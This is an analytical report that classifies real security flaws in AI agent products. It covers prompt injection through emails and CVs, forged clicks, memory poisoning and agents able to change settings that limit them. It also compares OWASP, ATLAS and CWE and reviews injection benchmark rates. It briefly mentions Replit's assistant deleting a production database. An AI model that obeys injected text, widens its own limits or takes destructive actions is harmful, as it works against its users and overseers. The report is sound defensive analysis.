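If each agent has its own narrow role, an attacker who takes one over should not automatically reach the rest. Torkura recommends limiting each agent to its own software, memory and code interpreter, and requiring authorisation for every request from one agent to another. A company can also group agents by sensitivity, so that a public agent cannot call one that handles payments.

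This takes ongoing work, because someone has to decide what access each agent needs and revise its role when its tools change. Agents that work together also need some access to one another, which an attacker could still use. And a narrow role would not protect the compromised agent's own data. The shop's finance records might be safe, but anyone who stole the customer-service agent's credentials could still read its conversations with customers.

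Software can help check the roles. On 3 December, EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* reported that Amazon examines agents' access controls with a system called Greenlight. Automated reasoning uses logic to work out what a set of rules allows, so it can find a forbidden route without anyone trying it. It could show that the customer-service agent can call the finance agent, but the shop would still have to decide whether to allow that.

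## Sorting the cases into families

Other cases besides AgentCorruption are hard to label, and the published labels often don't help. Spain's record of EchoLeak and Microsoft's record of the Copilot settings flaw both use CWE-77, command injection. But EchoLeak let an email carry company data out, while the Copilot flaw let an agent rewrite the settings that governed its own approvals, so a developer who fixed one would learn very little about the other.

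### What a good classification needs

Computer scientists have been sorting security flaws since the 1970s. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) documents 50 flaws and sorts each one by how it entered the system, when it entered, and where it appeared. The paper argues that a taxonomy always contains a theory of the things it sorts, because its designers decide what to record and which differences matter.

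The Texas A&M researchers sorted OpenClaw's flaws mainly by component, which shows maintainers which code to examine. ASTELD sorted them partly by attack method, so maintainers can see what attackers may try. Neither classification directly shows the developer of a different product which check to add.

A classification for that purpose needs a clear rule that different people can apply with the same result. Its groups should overlap as little as possible and help people repair or prevent flaws.

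*A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (Bishop and Bailey, 1996) compares an ideal scheme to the classification of animals, in which two animals of the same species always end up in the same place. Three earlier schemes for security flaws failed this test because the same flaw could go in more than one place. Without this repeatability, counts of known cases are unreliable, because one person might file ShadowPrompt under cross-site scripting and another might file it under prompt injection.

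Landwehr and colleagues made their categories mutually exclusive where they could, but accepted some overlap because this was often impossible at the finer levels. They gave failures to check identity and authority their own category because there were so many, although these could also count as validation errors. They generally included a category only if it might help an analyst find flaws or a developer prevent them. This test is sensible for agent products too, since a developer loses little by merging two groups that need the same repair.

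They also warned against drawing conclusions from the number of flaws in each category. Their 50 cases were not a random sample, and a system could be missing because nobody had tested it thoroughly. The same caution applies to agent products, because researchers have examined OpenClaw far more closely than most.

### Six families

The table below sorts each vulnerability by the missing check that let the product treat an attacker's influence as the owner's. This rule does not come from a published scheme. The owner is the person or organisation whose authority the agent uses. Influence includes hostile text, a forged click, a copied display name or a changed file.

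To apply the rule, a tester traces the attack from the attacker to the harm and looks for points where the product treated the attacker's influence as the owner's decision. If there are several, the tester sorts the case by the earliest one where a check could have stopped the attack while still letting the product do its job. Copilot has to read mail from strangers, for example, so EchoLeak belongs with the cases where the product didn't limit where data could go.

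| Family | Missing check | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Caller identity assumed from origin, location or name | Evidence that the owner made the request, beyond a trusted address, computer or account name | ShadowPrompt, ClaudeBleed, the forged click, Dispatch, OpenClaw's local connections and changeable sender names, SearchLeak, planted recommendations |
| Untrusted content read with a way out for data | A limit in ordinary code on where the agent's output can send data | EchoLeak, ReLeak, ForcedLeak, GrafanaGhost, the Rovo leak that PromptArmor found |
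| Tool confusion | A check that confines a tool's text to that tool and to wording the owner approved | The WhatsApp demonstration |
| Memory poisoning | A check on who or what supplied an entry before the agent relies on it | ChatGPT's false memories, Claude Code's memory files, Bedrock Agents' session summaries |
| Limits the agent can influence | A check that the owner, not the agent, set the values a limit depends on | The Copilot, Codex and Cursor flaws, Strands Agents Tools, Kiro, Claude Code's unprotected settings file |
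| Oversized or shared agent identity | Authorisation that confines each agent to its own data and tools | AgentCorruption, probably Google's rogue agent |

The rule sometimes puts a case in a different family than its usual name suggests. Planted recommendations are a form of memory poisoning, but they belong in the first family because checking text that arrives through a link would have stopped them before anything reached memory.

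The evidence is stronger for some families than for others. The evidence for tool confusion comes mainly from demonstrations by security companies, and Kraishan's scan of public MCP servers found no poisoned descriptions. The Google case probably belongs to the last family, but its cause is less clear than that of the Amazon case. Nobody has yet tested whether different people would sort the cases the same way, and they could disagree about what a product's job includes.

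Landwehr and colleagues had similar difficulty deciding whether letting users install their own programs is a security flaw. They concluded that it depends on the context. It would be a flaw in an air traffic control system, but a personal computer without it would seem absurdly restrictive. Similarly, a public chatbot has to accept messages from anyone, but a finance agent built for employees does not.

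### Flaws outside the six families

The table covers the main flaws in the seven cases, but some related flaws do not fit, including those in OpenClaw's command policy, GhostApproval and Plugin4Shell.

In all three cases, someone approved one thing and the product did another. The products did not compare what was approved with what actually ran, which is a good reason to treat these flaws as a seventh family. The swapped description in the WhatsApp demonstration had the same flaw, but it stays under tool confusion because a comparison would not have helped if the description had been hostile when the user first approved it.

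The email tool postmark-mcp is a different kind of case because its publisher added the harmful code on purpose. Landwehr and colleagues would call it a Trojan horse, a program that offers a useful service while exploiting its user's rights. They separated malicious flaws from accidental ones because the defences differ. More testing may catch a programmer's mistakes, but a dishonest publisher will try to hide the harmful code from reviewers.

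The rule also doesn't help with cases that have no attacker, such as when Replit's assistant deleted a production database. Better limits on the agent could have prevented the deletion, but the agent's own behaviour caused it, not someone else's influence.

### Is cross-site scripting a family or a route?

ShadowPrompt began with an XSS flaw on an old CAPTCHA page and ended with Claude following an attacker's instructions. When several weaknesses combine like this, MITRE calls them a chain if an attacker has to reach them one after another, and a composite if they all have to be present at the same time.

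MITRE calls the first weakness in a chain "primary" and the one it leads to "resultant". In its example, a calculation produces a number too large for the program to store, so the program sets aside too little memory and data overflows it.

ShadowPrompt is better described as a "chain" than a "composite", because the attacker had to use its two flaws in order. The primary flaw was the XSS flaw, which let the attacker run a script on a subdomain of claude.ai. The extension's loose rule then let that script send prompts as if it were the user. The case is an imperfect example of a chain, because the XSS flaw did not cause the loose rule.

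Under the sorting rule, the XSS flaw is a route into the first family. The attacker's script counted only as part of the CAPTCHA page until the extension accepted its message and treated it as the user's. Fixing the CAPTCHA would have closed only that route, and ClaudeBleed later exploited the extension's trust in the website without an XSS flaw.

Arkose Labs, however, could reasonably see the problem as an ordinary XSS flaw in its own code that needed an ordinary repair. MITRE points out that two code scanners may report different parts of the same chain and both be correct. People who disagree about whether ShadowPrompt was an XSS flaw or an origin flaw may likewise be describing different parts of its chain.

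### Is a forged click prompt injection?

Manifold classified its forged click as indirect prompt injection, although the attacker only chose when to start a prompt that Anthropic had written.

Manifold's label has some justification, because an attacker got a prompt into Claude's context and Claude followed it as if the user had asked. A team tracking everything that can make an agent act against its user's wishes would want to list the forged click alongside hostile emails.

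But the usual definition of prompt injection requires text that an attacker wrote. CWE's entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, is also a poor fit. According to CIRCL's copy of the entry, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, anyone using the label should check that the product failed to neutralise outside input when it built the prompt. Anthropic's nine prompts contained nothing to neutralise.

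A closer match is cross-site request forgery, an older flaw in which a hostile web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. The request is valid, but the visitor never chose to send it. Websites usually prevent this by requiring evidence that the request came from their own page. That defence would not be enough for Claude for Chrome, because the rogue script ran on Anthropic's page. The extension needed evidence of a real click, so the sorting rule puts the flaw under caller identity.

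### How OWASP groups agent risks

OWASP published a list of the ten main risks for agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario say in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the list responds to real incidents and had hundreds of contributors. The table matches each OWASP category to the closest of the six families.

| OWASP category | What it covers | Closest family |
|---|---|---|
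| Agent goal hijack | Hostile text changes what the agent is trying to do | Untrusted content with a way out |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Tool confusion |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent has or inherits more authority than it should | Oversized or shared identity |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Poisoned or impersonated tools and other components | Tool confusion, in part |
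| Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Limits the agent can influence, in part |
| Memory and context poisoning | False content steers the agent's later behaviour | Memory poisoning |
| Insecure communication between agents | Someone forges, alters or replays agents' messages | Caller identity, in part |
| Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | None |
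| Exploitation of human trust | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent | None |
| Rogue agents | An agent departs from its intended purpose | None |

Only memory poisoning has nearly the same boundaries in both schemes. The other OWASP categories are based on different properties of an attack, so one attack can belong in several. Supply chain vulnerabilities describe where an attack came from, unexpected code execution describes what it achieved, and cascading failures describe how far the damage spread.

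The categories overlap heavily, as prompt injection shows. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides on the list, mentions injected or manipulated text in its explanations of at least six of the ten categories. A case's category depends largely on what the injected text made the agent do.

This overlap would be a serious fault in a taxonomy of the kind Bishop and Bailey wanted, but it matters less in a list of priorities. A company can use the ten categories as a checklist without deciding which one a past incident belongs to. The categories also include dangers that the sorting rule leaves out, such as an agent that misbehaves without an attacker. OWASP gives the Replit incident as its example of a rogue agent.

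The names are less helpful for choosing a repair. OWASP gives EchoLeak as its example of goal hijack, a label that draws attention to how the model interprets its task rather than where its replies can send data.

OWASP also keeps an older, more general list for language-model applications. Its 2025 edition ranked prompt injection first and excessive agency, which covers agents with too many abilities or permissions, sixth. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that excessive agency rose to third in the 2026 edition. That fits AgentCorruption and several of the coding-agent flaws, where what the agent could do mattered more than how the attacker reached it. The higher rank draws attention to the problem but doesn't show developers which permissions to remove.

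### ATLAS and CWE

ATLAS, one of two MITRE catalogues relevant to agents, describes how attackers target AI systems. It is modelled on ATT&CK and groups techniques by the attacker's goal, such as gaining access or stealing data. Prompt injection is one of the techniques it lists.

ATLAS suits people who monitor running systems, because it helps them recognise the stages of an attack. It is less useful for finding a missing check. An attacker could use the same hostile email against Copilot and ChatGPT's memory, but Copilot needed a limit on outgoing data, while ChatGPT needed a check before it saved a memory entry.

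CWE comes closer to the families because it describes the errors that make attacks possible. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* explains that CWE grew out of PLOVER, a list that arranged more than 1,500 published vulnerabilities into about 290 types. Until then, people had often described a flaw by the method of attack or its consequences, which made it hard to see when two products shared the same mistake.

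CWE arranges weaknesses in four levels. Pillars are the most abstract, followed by classes, such as CWE-77 (command injection). Base weaknesses are specific enough to suggest how to detect and prevent them. One example is CWE-78, which covers injected operating system commands. Variants are the narrowest and usually concern a particular language or technology. For instance, CWE-95 covers outside input reaching a function that runs text as code.

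These levels help explain EchoLeak's labels. According to CIRCL, the prompt injection entry, CWE-1427, is a base weakness directly below CWE-77. Spain's record therefore gave EchoLeak a defensible label, but one level too general to show that a language model was involved. CIRCL's page lists only 29 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427, partly because, under the entry's guidance, indirect prompt injection may have a different root cause, such as the product trusting a source it should not have.

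In April 2026, version 4.20 of CWE added a view for AI products, numbered 1448. A view is a selection of entries for a particular audience, and MITRE does not allow people to use its number as a label for a vulnerability. This one contains 17 weaknesses. Several correspond roughly to the families:

- Missing authorisation (CWE-862) describes a product that does not check whether someone may perform an action. It covers some flaws in the caller identity family.
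- Execution with unnecessary privileges (CWE-250) fits AgentCorruption. The view gives "excessive agency", OWASP's term, as another name for it.
- Improper validation of generative AI output (CWE-1426) fits the Codex flaw.

None of the 17 specifically describes a false entry in an agent's memory or a tool description that changes how the agent uses another tool. Someone labelling those flaws would probably choose CWE-1427, which would group them with many other attacks that use hostile text.

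The current version is CWE 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, and MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0* still includes the AI view. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) describes a new way to record that two weaknesses overlap. Entries can now also state which aspects of a weakness they focus on, such as a behaviour or a type of technology. Both changes should help classify agent flaws, which often involve both an old error and a language model. MITRE also replaced the term "category" with "grouping" because people kept confusing categories with classes.

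Risk Based Prioritization, a guide to ranking vulnerabilities, says that MITRE designed CWE's main research view to be repeatable and to keep its groups separate. Those goals are hard to meet in practice because the results still depend on the people who use the catalogue. One OpenClaw flaw has differing labels, and one Cursor flaw has six.

### ShadowPrompt under each scheme

The sorting rule places ShadowPrompt under assumed caller identity. This explains why Anthropic's January repair was incomplete, since even the exact claude.ai address did not show that the user had asked for anything. The label does not cover the outdated CAPTCHA, so a team that relied only on the label might leave other old pages online.

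In OWASP's list for agents, this case most obviously fits goal hijack, because a website's instructions replaced the user's. It also fits the supply chain category, because the CAPTCHA came from another company.

The category is a less reliable guide to prevention. Sotiropoulos recommends that developers filter prompts and check their intent, but a request to read the user's files could pass both tests because a real user might type it. The recommendation to use signed goals comes closer to the missing check, but signing would have helped only if a script on a trusted web page could not produce the signature.

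ShadowPrompt belongs under prompt injection in OWASP's list for language-model applications, but it does not fit well as either direct or indirect injection. The attacker had no access to the user's side panel, and Claude did not find the text in a page it was reading.

ATLAS would record a sequence in which the victim visits a hostile page, the attacker injects a prompt, and Claude hands over an access token or private files. This would be the most useful description for someone investigating a possible attack, since each stage might leave evidence. But it would not lead a developer to the faulty rule, because it would be much the same whether the extension trusted every subdomain or only one address.

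CWE describes the two errors separately. The CAPTCHA flaw is CWE-79, cross-site scripting, which is in the AI view. The extension's loose rule is harder to place in that view. Missing authorisation is close, but the extension did have a check, which was too broad. CWE-346, origin validation error, fits better. It is in the full CWE list but was not among the AI view's 17 weaknesses in version 4.20.

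Together, the two CWE labels identify the faulty code at both companies more precisely than the other schemes do. But "cross-site scripting" and "origin validation error" don't convey how serious the combination was, because neither label shows that the script could reach an assistant logged in to the user's email.

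## Whether the families have structural causes

The six families group flaws by the check that was missing, but they don't explain why developers at different companies left out the same check. It could be coincidence, since some programming mistakes will match by chance. The alternative is a structural cause, a feature of how companies design, build or release agent products that predicts new flaws in a family.

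Four explanations recur in published work. They are compatible, and a single flaw can have more than one cause, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Models read instructions and data as one stream | Any product that reads outside text is exposed, and unrelated products fail in the same way |
| These are ordinary weaknesses in new products | The flaws match those in other software, and known fixes work on them |
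| Products check trust piecemeal | Flaws appear where components meet, and a repair in one place leaves the same mistake in another |
| Releases outrun review | Faster-moving projects have more flaws for their size, and slowing down reduces them |

Imagining a model that never followed an attacker's text helps to separate the one-stream explanation from the others. EchoLeak would have failed against a product built on that model, but the forged click in Claude for Chrome would still have worked, because Anthropic had written the prompt that Claude followed.

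### One stream of instructions and data

David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model whether a CV meets the company's requirements. The candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve the CV for interview. The model receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's sentence in one prompt and may act on either.

Engineers can prevent SQL injection, cross-site scripting and buffer overflows (in which input spills into memory meant for something else) by enforcing a separation between instructions and data. Language models lack this separation, and OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* gives its absence as the root cause of prompt injection, according to Help Net Security.

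Attacks that worked on products with little code in common support a structural explanation. In Copilot, Agentforce, ChatGPT and Amazon Bedrock Agents, text from an outsider steered the model. These products came from four companies, so a coding error at one can't explain the attacks on the others.

The explanation predicts that such attacks will remain possible, but not how common they will be. In Anthropic's tests, a newer model resisted more of them. The explanation also doesn't predict how much harm an attack will do, which depends partly on the model's tools. A model that obeys the hidden sentence in the CV can recommend a poor candidate, and if it has access to the payroll, it could also send that candidate money. David C advises developers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. Developers choose those tools, and the checks on them, as part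 of ordinary software design.

### Ordinary weaknesses in new products

Shifat and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for the ordinary-weakness explanation. They searched GitHub's security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as model names and agent frameworks, and found 295 that affected 133 software packages. They found no new class of weakness. The common ones included code injection, cross-site scripting, command injection and unsafe deserialisation, in which a program rebuilds stored data without checking it and may run an attacker's code. Command injection and unsafe deserialisation each appeared 22 times.

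That result partly reflects the method. The researchers counted the labels already on the advisories. These labels come from the existing CWE catalogue, so an advisory's author could have filed a new kind of error under an old name. The search also picked up software with little connection to language models. The researchers classed 226 advisories as affecting packages built around such models, 34 as affecting packages that often support them, and 35 as affecting packages with some other main purpose.

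Two of the researchers then read a random sample of 100 of the 260 advisories likely connected to language models and assigned them to OWASP's 2025 risk categories. They judged that 44% involved supply chain risks, 20% excessive agency and 18% prompt injection. They gave 37% of the advisories more than one label. Before they settled their differences, their agreement was 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is good for judgements of this kind, though individual cases are still open to dispute.

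The source of the data probably explains much of the large supply chain share. GitHub's advisories mostly cover packages that other developers build on, so a flaw in one almost always puts someone's supply chain at risk.

Ten of the 18 prompt-injection advisories also involved excessive agency, and ten involved improper output handling, in which software uses a model's output without checking it. Seven involved all three. In such a case, the attacker's text influences what the model passes to a tool, no code checks it, and the tool runs a command. The advisory may record only command injection, the most common weakness label among the excessive-agency cases, so an ordinary label doesn't rule out an attack that came through the model.

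MITRE leans towards explaining the families as ordinary software weaknesses. Of the 17 weaknesses in its selection for AI products, 13 are general and only four are specific to AI. According to a note in the catalogue, many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from weaknesses found in most kinds of software.

The same note suggests that the distinction between "control" and "data" may be less deep than AI researchers assume. CWE describes weaknesses as insecure behaviour. An agent that sends a file to a stranger without checking authorisation behaves insecurely, whether the cause is a coding error, a bad setting or a hostile email. This is a sensible warning against treating prompt injection as entirely new, but it addresses how to describe a flaw rather than how to repair one, which is the subject of David C's argument. Calling the behaviour "missing authorisation" gives the developer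 something to fix in the sending tool, but the model remains just as easy to mislead.

Ma and colleagues separate the two explanations more clearly by asking whether an attack needs a model. In their dataset of 2,888 flaws in open-source AI components, only 41 needed a model for the attack to work, and another 75 had some real connection to language models. They report that only 11 of the 1,229 vulnerabilities in an earlier dataset required a model as part of the attack.

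These figures show that most recorded flaws in AI software would exist without the model. They are weaker evidence about agents, because many of the components are libraries for training or running models and involve no agent. Only seven of the 41 cases depended on a model choosing a tool or supplying its inputs. The count also excludes cases with too little evidence, so 41 may be an undercount.

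Ma and colleagues had automated repair tools try to patch the vulnerabilities in their dataset, and the tools did worse on the 41 that needed a model than on other flaws in model-related software. This suggests that the 41 are not ordinary flaws in every respect. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both. A human developer might do better, but the model's output would still have to affect the rest of the program for the feature to work.

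### Whether prompt injection ties the incidents together

Help Net Security, summarising OWASP's 2026 report, writes that prompt injection connects most of the incidents in it. But the Texas A&M study of OpenClaw classified only 11 of 470 advisories under the model's context.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from counting different things. The claim about OWASP's incidents concerns the attacker's technique, while the OpenClaw study sorted flaws by the component that contained them. Suppose a hostile email leads OpenClaw to request a command, and the command policy wrongly allows it. Someone investigating the incident would correctly call it prompt injection. The maintainers would also be correct to publish an advisory about the command policy, because that is the code they can fix.

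However, prompt injection seems unlikely to be the route to most of the flaws in OpenClaw's gateway and chat channels, which account for more than half of its advisories. An attacker who steals a gateway token or guesses the gateway's password doesn't need to mislead the model.

Some of the incidents in Help Net Security's article don't involve prompt injection either. In March 2026, for example, an attacker used a stolen publishing credential to upload altered versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects many agent frameworks to language models. People downloaded the altered versions nearly 47,000 times in three hours. The postmark-mcp package also caused harm without a hostile instruction. The article gives no count to support "most". OWASP maps prompt injection to six of its ten agent risks, but the mapping doesn't show how often injection contributes to them.

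OWASP's own incident data complicates the claim further. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications, updated in August 2026, still ranks prompt injection first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) says OWASP analysed 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. A practitioner vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

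OWASP argues that the count is low because teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be true, but testing it would require figures on failed attacks, which the incidents don't provide. In the sample that Shifat and colleagues read, the advisories' original labels had not captured the part that prompt injection played, which suggests a more mundane reason for the low count.

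By contrast, both the vote and the incidents supported excessive agency's rise to third place. In OWASP (2026), the announcement of the new edition, Michael Bargury of Zenity says experts and the record agree most clearly on this risk. Zenity sponsors the project and sells products that address the problem, but the agreement makes sense because an agent's permissions are part of the surrounding software, where a vulnerability database can record them.

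### Trust checked piecemeal

The OpenClaw researchers' central finding was that trust decisions were made separately in each component. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) makes a similar diagnosis of several products. The article argues that four pieces of research from about ten days in July 2026, beginning with the forged click, expose the same flaw.

Almost any vulnerability looks like misplaced trust once someone has exploited it, so that explanation is useful only if it makes a prediction that could fail. It predicts that fixing one boundary will leave the same mistake at another. The incomplete patches to Claude for Chrome fit that prediction, and so does OpenClaw, whose maintainers had added a check to its control page but not to its agent tools.

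Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents, provides evidence from outside the seven cases. The security company Expel reviewed six Langflow vulnerabilities that showed signs of exploitation. Three let people run code without authenticating. A fourth arose because Langflow accepted requests from any website a logged-in user visited. In a fifth, Langflow checked that the user had logged in but not that they owned the workflow they asked to run. Identity, request origin and workflow ownership need separate checks, and adding a login would not have verified ownership.

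All of these are well-known mistakes in web software, so they also support the ordinary-weakness explanation. The two explanations differ on where to look. Someone reviewing a single component should notice if its developer forgot a standard check, but when each component's assumption is reasonable and only the combination is unsafe, a reviewer has to follow a request through the whole product. The three OpenClaw flaws that together let an attacker run any command came from this kind of unsafe combination.

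Large web applications also have this problem. Agents probably make it worse, because one request may pass through a web page, an extension, a model, a tool and a cloud service, and different teams or companies often build these components.

### Releases that outrun review

The release-speed explanation seems plausible. If a project publishes a new version every few hours, a reviewer may not finish reviewing one before the next appears.

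Help Net Security gives OWASP's figures for 53 agent projects. VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* describes them as a snapshot of GitHub data from April 2026. The workflow platform n8n had the most security advisories, with 57. Claude Code had 22, AutoGPT 15, Dify 13 and Roo-Code 11. Seven projects released updates at least daily, and the fastest, trycua/cua, averaged one every eight hours.

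These counts can't establish that speed causes flaws, for several reasons:

- **The rankings don't match.** The fastest project is not among the five with the most advisories.
- **The projects differ in age and popularity.** According to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases AI Security Report*, n8n has six years of development behind it, more than 570 releases and about 183,000 GitHub stars. That averages out at roughly one release every four days, though the recent pace may be faster. It also means that n8n has had more time to accumulate flaws and more people to find them.
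- **An advisory needs a willing publisher.** A project that fixes its flaws quietly, or never looks for them, will have a low count.
- **The cause can run the other way.** Maintainers usually ship a repair as a new release, so a project with many known flaws will release more often.

The totals also depend on who is counting. Expel tracks 161 CVEs for n8n and 50 for Anthropic's Claude products. OpenClaw had 470 advisories by mid-April but is not in OWASP's top five, so the survey must have left it out or counted differently.

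A fairer test would compare the number of flaws per change in the same project before and after its development slowed. It could also examine whether new flaws tend to occur in recently written code.

The cases give mixed evidence on whether haste causes these flaws. OpenAI shipped ChatGPT's Mac and Android apps without a check that the web version already had, which looks like an oversight caused by haste. But Anthropic put out eight releases of its extension without repairing the forged-click flaw. It had known about the flaw throughout, so a shortage of review time is a poor explanation. Frequent releases can also shorten the time users are exposed to a flaw. According to Oasis, OpenClaw's maintainers fixed the password-guessing flaw within 24 hours.

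*Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* (Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues) reports that CVEs in agent software rose from 74 in 2024 to 263 in 2025, while CVEs of all kinds grew by 17.9%. Hasty development could cause such a rise, but so could more products or more researchers examining them.

### What the public record leaves out

All four explanations rest on disclosed flaws, and some kinds of flaw are more likely than others to be missing from the record. The forged click, Plugin4Shell and AgentCorruption had no CVE number when reporters looked for one. OpenAI and Amazon did not accept reports of false memories in their products as security flaws. A study based on CVE records would miss most of these, which are largely design problems rather than coding errors.

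Vendors' disclosure policies tend to have the same effect. In the policies that Piao and colleagues examined, all 17 entries on unauthorised data access and broken authorisation accepted reports, while some of those on prompt injection excluded them. Seven vendors excluded some reports because they expected a model to behave that way. Google's policy says that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features", but the company sends such reports to a separate channel rather than refusing them.

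Researchers have a better chance of getting a finding accepted if they can describe it as broken authorisation rather than as a misled model. This probably makes the ordinary-weakness explanation look stronger than it is. However, only a few vendor policies are relevant here, because most vendors don't mention AI flaws at all.

Researchers' choice of targets distorts the record too. Girnus and colleagues, who work for a security vendor, found that AI-related CVEs rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, and they attribute the increase to a single audit of Google's TensorFlow software. They also expect more findings in AI infrastructure now that Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, has a category for it. An audit or a new contest category can change the count even if the products are as secure as before.

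Only 664 of the 6,086 AI-related CVEs in the same dataset also had a weakness label. The most common labels were cross-site scripting and code injection, as one would expect if the weaknesses were ordinary, but nobody knows whether the unlabeled 89% follow the same pattern.

The record shows which flaws exist far better than which ones attackers use. Expel found evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of the more than 1,250 AI-related CVEs it reviewed. It counted published demonstration code and scores that predict future attacks as evidence, so criminals have probably used a smaller share of these CVEs. The figure also excludes undetected attacks and attacks on flaws without a CVE number. Some of Expel's totals are inconsistent, such as its count of OpenClaw CVEs, which is 102 in one place and 96 in another.

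### Which explanation fits each family

On this evidence, release speed is not the best explanation for any of the six families. It may make all of them more common, but it doesn't predict which check will be missing. The other three explanations fit some families much better than others.

| Family | Would the flaw survive a model that never obeyed an attacker? | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|
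| Caller identity assumed from origin, location or name | Yes | Piecemeal trust |
| Untrusted content read with a way out for data | No | One stream, with ordinary gaps at the exits |
| Tool confusion | Mostly no | One stream |
| Memory poisoning | Sometimes | Piecemeal trust, with one stream as the usual way in |
| Limits the agent can influence | Yes | Piecemeal trust |
| Oversized or shared agent identity | Yes | Ordinary weakness |

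In caller-identity failures, the software presents someone else's request as the user's, so the model isn't at fault for following it. The individual errors are ordinary, such as a rule that accepts too many web addresses. The lack of a shared check, as in OpenClaw's chat adapters, better explains why they recur.

The **untrusted content with a way out** family gives the one-stream explanation its best support. After Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, the ReLeak researchers got data out of the same product by other routes, still starting from a hostile email. We would expect this if each fix blocks one route but leaves the model as easy to mislead as before. The flaws that let the data out were ordinary faults in code and settings.

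A tool's description has to influence the model, so developers can't fix tool confusion by making the model ignore descriptions. The client's failure to notice a changed description was a more ordinary mistake. The theoretical argument for a structural cause is stronger than the evidence, which is thin because it comes mainly from demonstrations.

In memory poisoning, hostile text usually enters memory through the model, but an installation script changed Claude Code's memory files directly. A false fact can also do harm without containing an instruction. In all these cases, the product relied on a stored entry without checking where it came from. Dash and colleagues likewise traced more of the weaknesses to the surrounding software than to the model.

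**Limits the agent can influence.** In Copilot, Codex and Cursor, one part of the product enforced a limit while another let the agent change something the limit depended on. Codex, for example, could have widened its own sandbox by naming the wrong folder, even with no attacker present. The one-stream explanation accounts for how an attacker could exploit this, but not for why the agent could affect the limit.

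**Oversized identity.** Of the six families, this one seems the most likely to become rare, as SQL injection did, once vendors adopt better defaults. Security engineers warned against unnecessary privileges long before agents existed, and Torkura reached other agents' data on Amazon's platform without any prompt injection. Amazon reduced the exposure with the known remedy, narrowing the default role. The Google case might not fit this pattern, because its cause is less certain.

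## What the families imply for testing before release

One test is unlikely to find both a model that a hostile email can mislead and a cloud role with too many permissions, because these flaws have different causes. The main agent security figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish are attack success rates for indirect prompt injection, meaning the share of test attacks that make an agent do what the attacker wanted. Developers can use these rates to assess some of the six families but can learn almost nothing from them about others.

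### Current results for prompt injection

Developers report these rates in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's testing. Some of the rates come from a benchmark run by Gray Swan, a security company that holds public contests in hijacking agents. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan created the benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several model developers. The benchmark has 37 scenarios in which an agent meets hostile text while coding, using tools or operating a computer. Gray Swan chose contest attacks that had worked on several models.

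The table gives the average chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds in a scenario. The GPT figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The other figures, including that for Google's model, come from Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
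| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

Comparisons between companies are rough. The two cards report results on slightly different sets of attacks, 1,804 for Anthropic and 1,810 for OpenAI. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection, while the other models may have had extra safeguards. The figures also describe September's models, and both companies released newer ones in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026; OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026).

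This benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, so the attacker cannot adapt to the model under test, and the score depends on which attacks are in the set. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 when the model came out. By September the rate was 4.8%, after the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. A change in how the Claude models were tested may account for some of the rise.

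Anthropic's other tests give the attacker more help. Three of them use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that practises on the scenarios it is later scored on. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | How the attacks were prepared | Without injection safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | Practised on the 40 test scenarios against earlier Claude models | 9.26% | 2.05% |
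| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | Practised for longer on the same 40 scenarios, with more varied attacks | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Computer use | 200 | Optimised on the 14 test scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browser use | 10 | Developed against Claude Opus 4.7, then reused in 110 scenarios | 2.64% | 0% |

Anthropic regards the stronger coding attacker as a stress test, because real attackers rarely know the product's exact setup or get so many attempts. Even so, the score rose from 9% to 57% on the same scenarios, so a low score may be due to a weak attacker as much as to the model's resistance to attack.

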